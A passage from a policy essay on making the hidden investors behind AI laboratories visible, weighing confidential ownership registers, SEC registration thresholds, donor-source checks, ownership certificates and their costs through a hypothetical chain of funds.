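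Confidentiality has two drawbacks. Hackers or officials could leak the names, so the agency should collect no more personal information than it needs. The agency could also find L and not tell the example lab, perhaps because investigators wanted to watch what L did. The lab might then keep sending technical information to V. The law could require officials to warn a laboratory about a listed owner unless a court agreed to a delay.

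A compromise would be to publish the names of owners with stakes above 5% and keep the names of those with stakes between 1% and 5% confidential. The public could then see who might influence a laboratory's decisions, and officials could check many of the smaller investors. L would appear only in the confidential part.

### Should large private companies have to report like listed ones?

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that AI companies can raise too much money without publicly disclosing their finances and risks. Before 2012, a US company generally had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders on its register, which they note helped push Google and Facebook onto the stock market. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the wealth or expertise tests for private investors, and left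 employees who received shares as pay out of the count.

They propose three changes:

- count the investors behind an SPV instead of treating it as one shareholder;
- narrow the exclusion for employees;
- make companies register with the SEC after they have raised a certain amount privately, for example $1 billion over their lifetime, or have 250 shareholders.

Discovery Loop's first funding round, of $1.2 billion, would have exceeded the money limit. The example lab would probably have to register too. It would then publish audited accounts, but L's stake could stay hidden because the duty to identify shareholders applies only to stakes above 5%. Counting the investors behind V needn't reveal L either, because the lab would need only their number, not their names, and it might count F as one investor.

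The paper predates Anthropic's October registration statement to the SEC for a stock-market listing (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and most neolabs remain private, so the argument still applies to them.

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), by contrast, would extend lighter reporting requirements to more listed companies. A newly listed company would qualify for at least five years, regardless of its size. The SEC estimated that companies with lighter requirements would make up 81% of those that report to it but account for only 6.5% of the total value of publicly traded shares. The proposal would not change the reporting duty of investors who own more than 5% of a company's shares.

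Registration is expensive for a small company. An industry task force found in 2011 that companies paid an average of $2.5 million to meet the rules for going public and $1.5 million a year to comply afterwards. Costs have probably risen since, but even $5 million would be only 0.5% of the $1 billion a laboratory could raise under Strauss and colleagues' limit. Laboratories may worry more about revealing to competitors how much they spend and when their cash will run out.

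### Checks on the source of large gifts

Banks already ask some customers to prove where their money came from. AI research organisations could ask the same of anyone who gives more than $250,000 in a year, the threshold at which US universities must report foreign money. They should count gifts from every company and foundation the donor controls, so that a donor can't avoid the check by splitting a large gift into small ones.

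Suppose L gave $2 million to a foundation, which passed it to a university's AI laboratory the next month. The university could probably identify L from the foundation's bank statements. It might not be able to if L had funded the foundation years earlier, since it would see only the foundation's investments and savings. For a cryptocurrency gift like the one MIRI received, a public ledger would show which accounts had held the money, but not necessarily who owned them.

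Staff who vet funding should not report to the people seeking it. A separate compliance officer with the power to refuse gifts might have stopped Jeffrey Epstein's donations to MIT.

Even a careful check of bank statements would probably not have exposed the fraud at FTX. Someone would have had to examine the company's internal accounts.

A government requirement to disclose donors could conflict with the US Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on donor privacy. A requirement limited to large gifts for advanced AI research would be much narrower than the Californian rule that the court struck down, but donors could still challenge it. A university's own policy is less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, particularly at a private university, because the constitutional limit applies to governments.

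### What laboratories can do alone

Anthropic and OpenAI already declare unapproved share transfers void. OpenAI also requires consent before a shareholder uses shares as security for a loan. This could stop a hidden lender from acquiring the shares if the borrower failed to repay.

A laboratory can't rely on intermediaries to enforce these restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported that Sydecar, one of the firms Anthropic had named, said it was an administrator and that a deal's sponsors had to confirm they had the necessary consents. In the same report, Unicorns Exchange, which Anthropic had also named, said it only introduced buyers and sellers, who were responsible for evaluating the deal.

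Anthropic's ban on SPVs would have kept V out of the example lab. But L could still have invested through an ordinary venture-capital fund, and the lab would have seen only the fund's name.

An **ownership certificate** could fill this gap. Before selling shares, the lab would require V's organiser to identify every owner above a chosen threshold and attach a certificate from F's manager. F's manager would in turn have to identify L and get a certificate from it, and so on until the chain reached individual people. Each person would sign only for the owners they could identify. The certificate could also state where the money came from and require updates within 30 days of a change.

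If a certificate turned out to be false, the contract could let the lab buy back V's shares at the original price. By failing to check the certificate, V's organiser would then lose any gain on the shares, even if the lie came from F's manager.

F's manager may already have promised L confidentiality. An independent law firm could collect the names, compare them with government lists and tell the lab only whether it had found a problem. This would protect lawful investors' privacy, but the lab would have to trust the firm. The lab would also be less likely to notice a conflict of interest that appears on no list, such as an investor's secret ownership of one of its suppliers.

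The lab can limit what investors gain, even if it never learns their names, by giving V only financial reports and selling it non-voting shares. Strategic partners hold most of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, and a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This structure makes it hard for any outside investor, hidden or not, to take control, but it also gives the founders a great deal of power.

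Finally, the lab could refuse V's $900 million unless it learned who supplied the money. This is easy for a lab with more offers than it needs, but one with three months of cash left may tolerate V's refusal to answer, especially if a rival would take the money without asking.

A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove that advantage. A proposal published by Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would bind all frontier developers. A government supervisor and the federal courts could hear appeals. Such an organisation could require every laboratory to use the same ownership certificate, although the proposal doesn't specifically suggest this. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body. That concern applies here because laboratories would be helping to decide whose money they could accept.

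### What would it cost laboratories and investors?

The closest official cost estimate is for the federal ownership register, which now exempts American companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required companies to identify their beneficial owners and the people who filed the papers to create the company. FinCEN expected a first report to cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for one with a complex structure. It estimated a first-year total of roughly $22.7 billion for some 32.6 million companies.

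A register for AI laboratories would be tiny by comparison. Suppose 40 neolabs each had 100 investors above a 1% threshold, the largest possible number, and tracing each one cost as much as a complex FinCEN report:

40 × 100 × $2,600 = $10.4 million

That is less than 0.03% of the $40 billion that Radical Ventures says such laboratories have raised. Tracing owners through several countries could cost much more than FinCEN's estimate, but ten times that estimate would still be only about 0.3% of the money raised. The burden would be heavier for small laboratories, because a laboratory with five people has no legal department. Exempting laboratories below both the spending and computing thresholds would protect most of the small ones.

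**Lost investment** could cost more than the paperwork. Some investors would put their money into laboratories in countries that require less disclosure, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much would move. Large foreign funds already answer detailed questions when CFIUS reviews their investments, so a confidential filing shouldn't deter many of them. Some of the lost investment would be money the rule is meant to keep out. The risk is greater for a new laboratory with few offers, which might lose an honest investor who had promised clients confidentiality.

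Another objection is that disclosure would encourage **suspicion of lawful foreign investors**. In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineering professor at MIT, with concealing ties to China from the Department of Energy. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not been required to disclose those ties.

Clearer disclosure rules might have prevented that prosecution. Under a fair rule, every investor would answer the same questions, and officials would restrict people because of a government listing or evidence of a relevant connection, not their nationality or birthplace. A cautious laboratory might still reject all Chinese investors because rejecting them costs less than investigating them. Officials could discourage this by offering to vet investors within a fixed time and give the laboratory a decision it could rely on.

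Any of these measures could also create false confidence. Suppose F's manager names a nominee in Singapore instead of L. Officials might stop looking, whereas with a blank entry they would have known that something was missing. The register should therefore show whether anyone has verified an entry or the investor only reported it. Officials could compare a sample of filings with bank records and fund administrators' files. Many false answers would still get through, but a signed false statement would let prosecutors charge F's manager, if they could reach him, and give the lab grounds to cancel V's investment.
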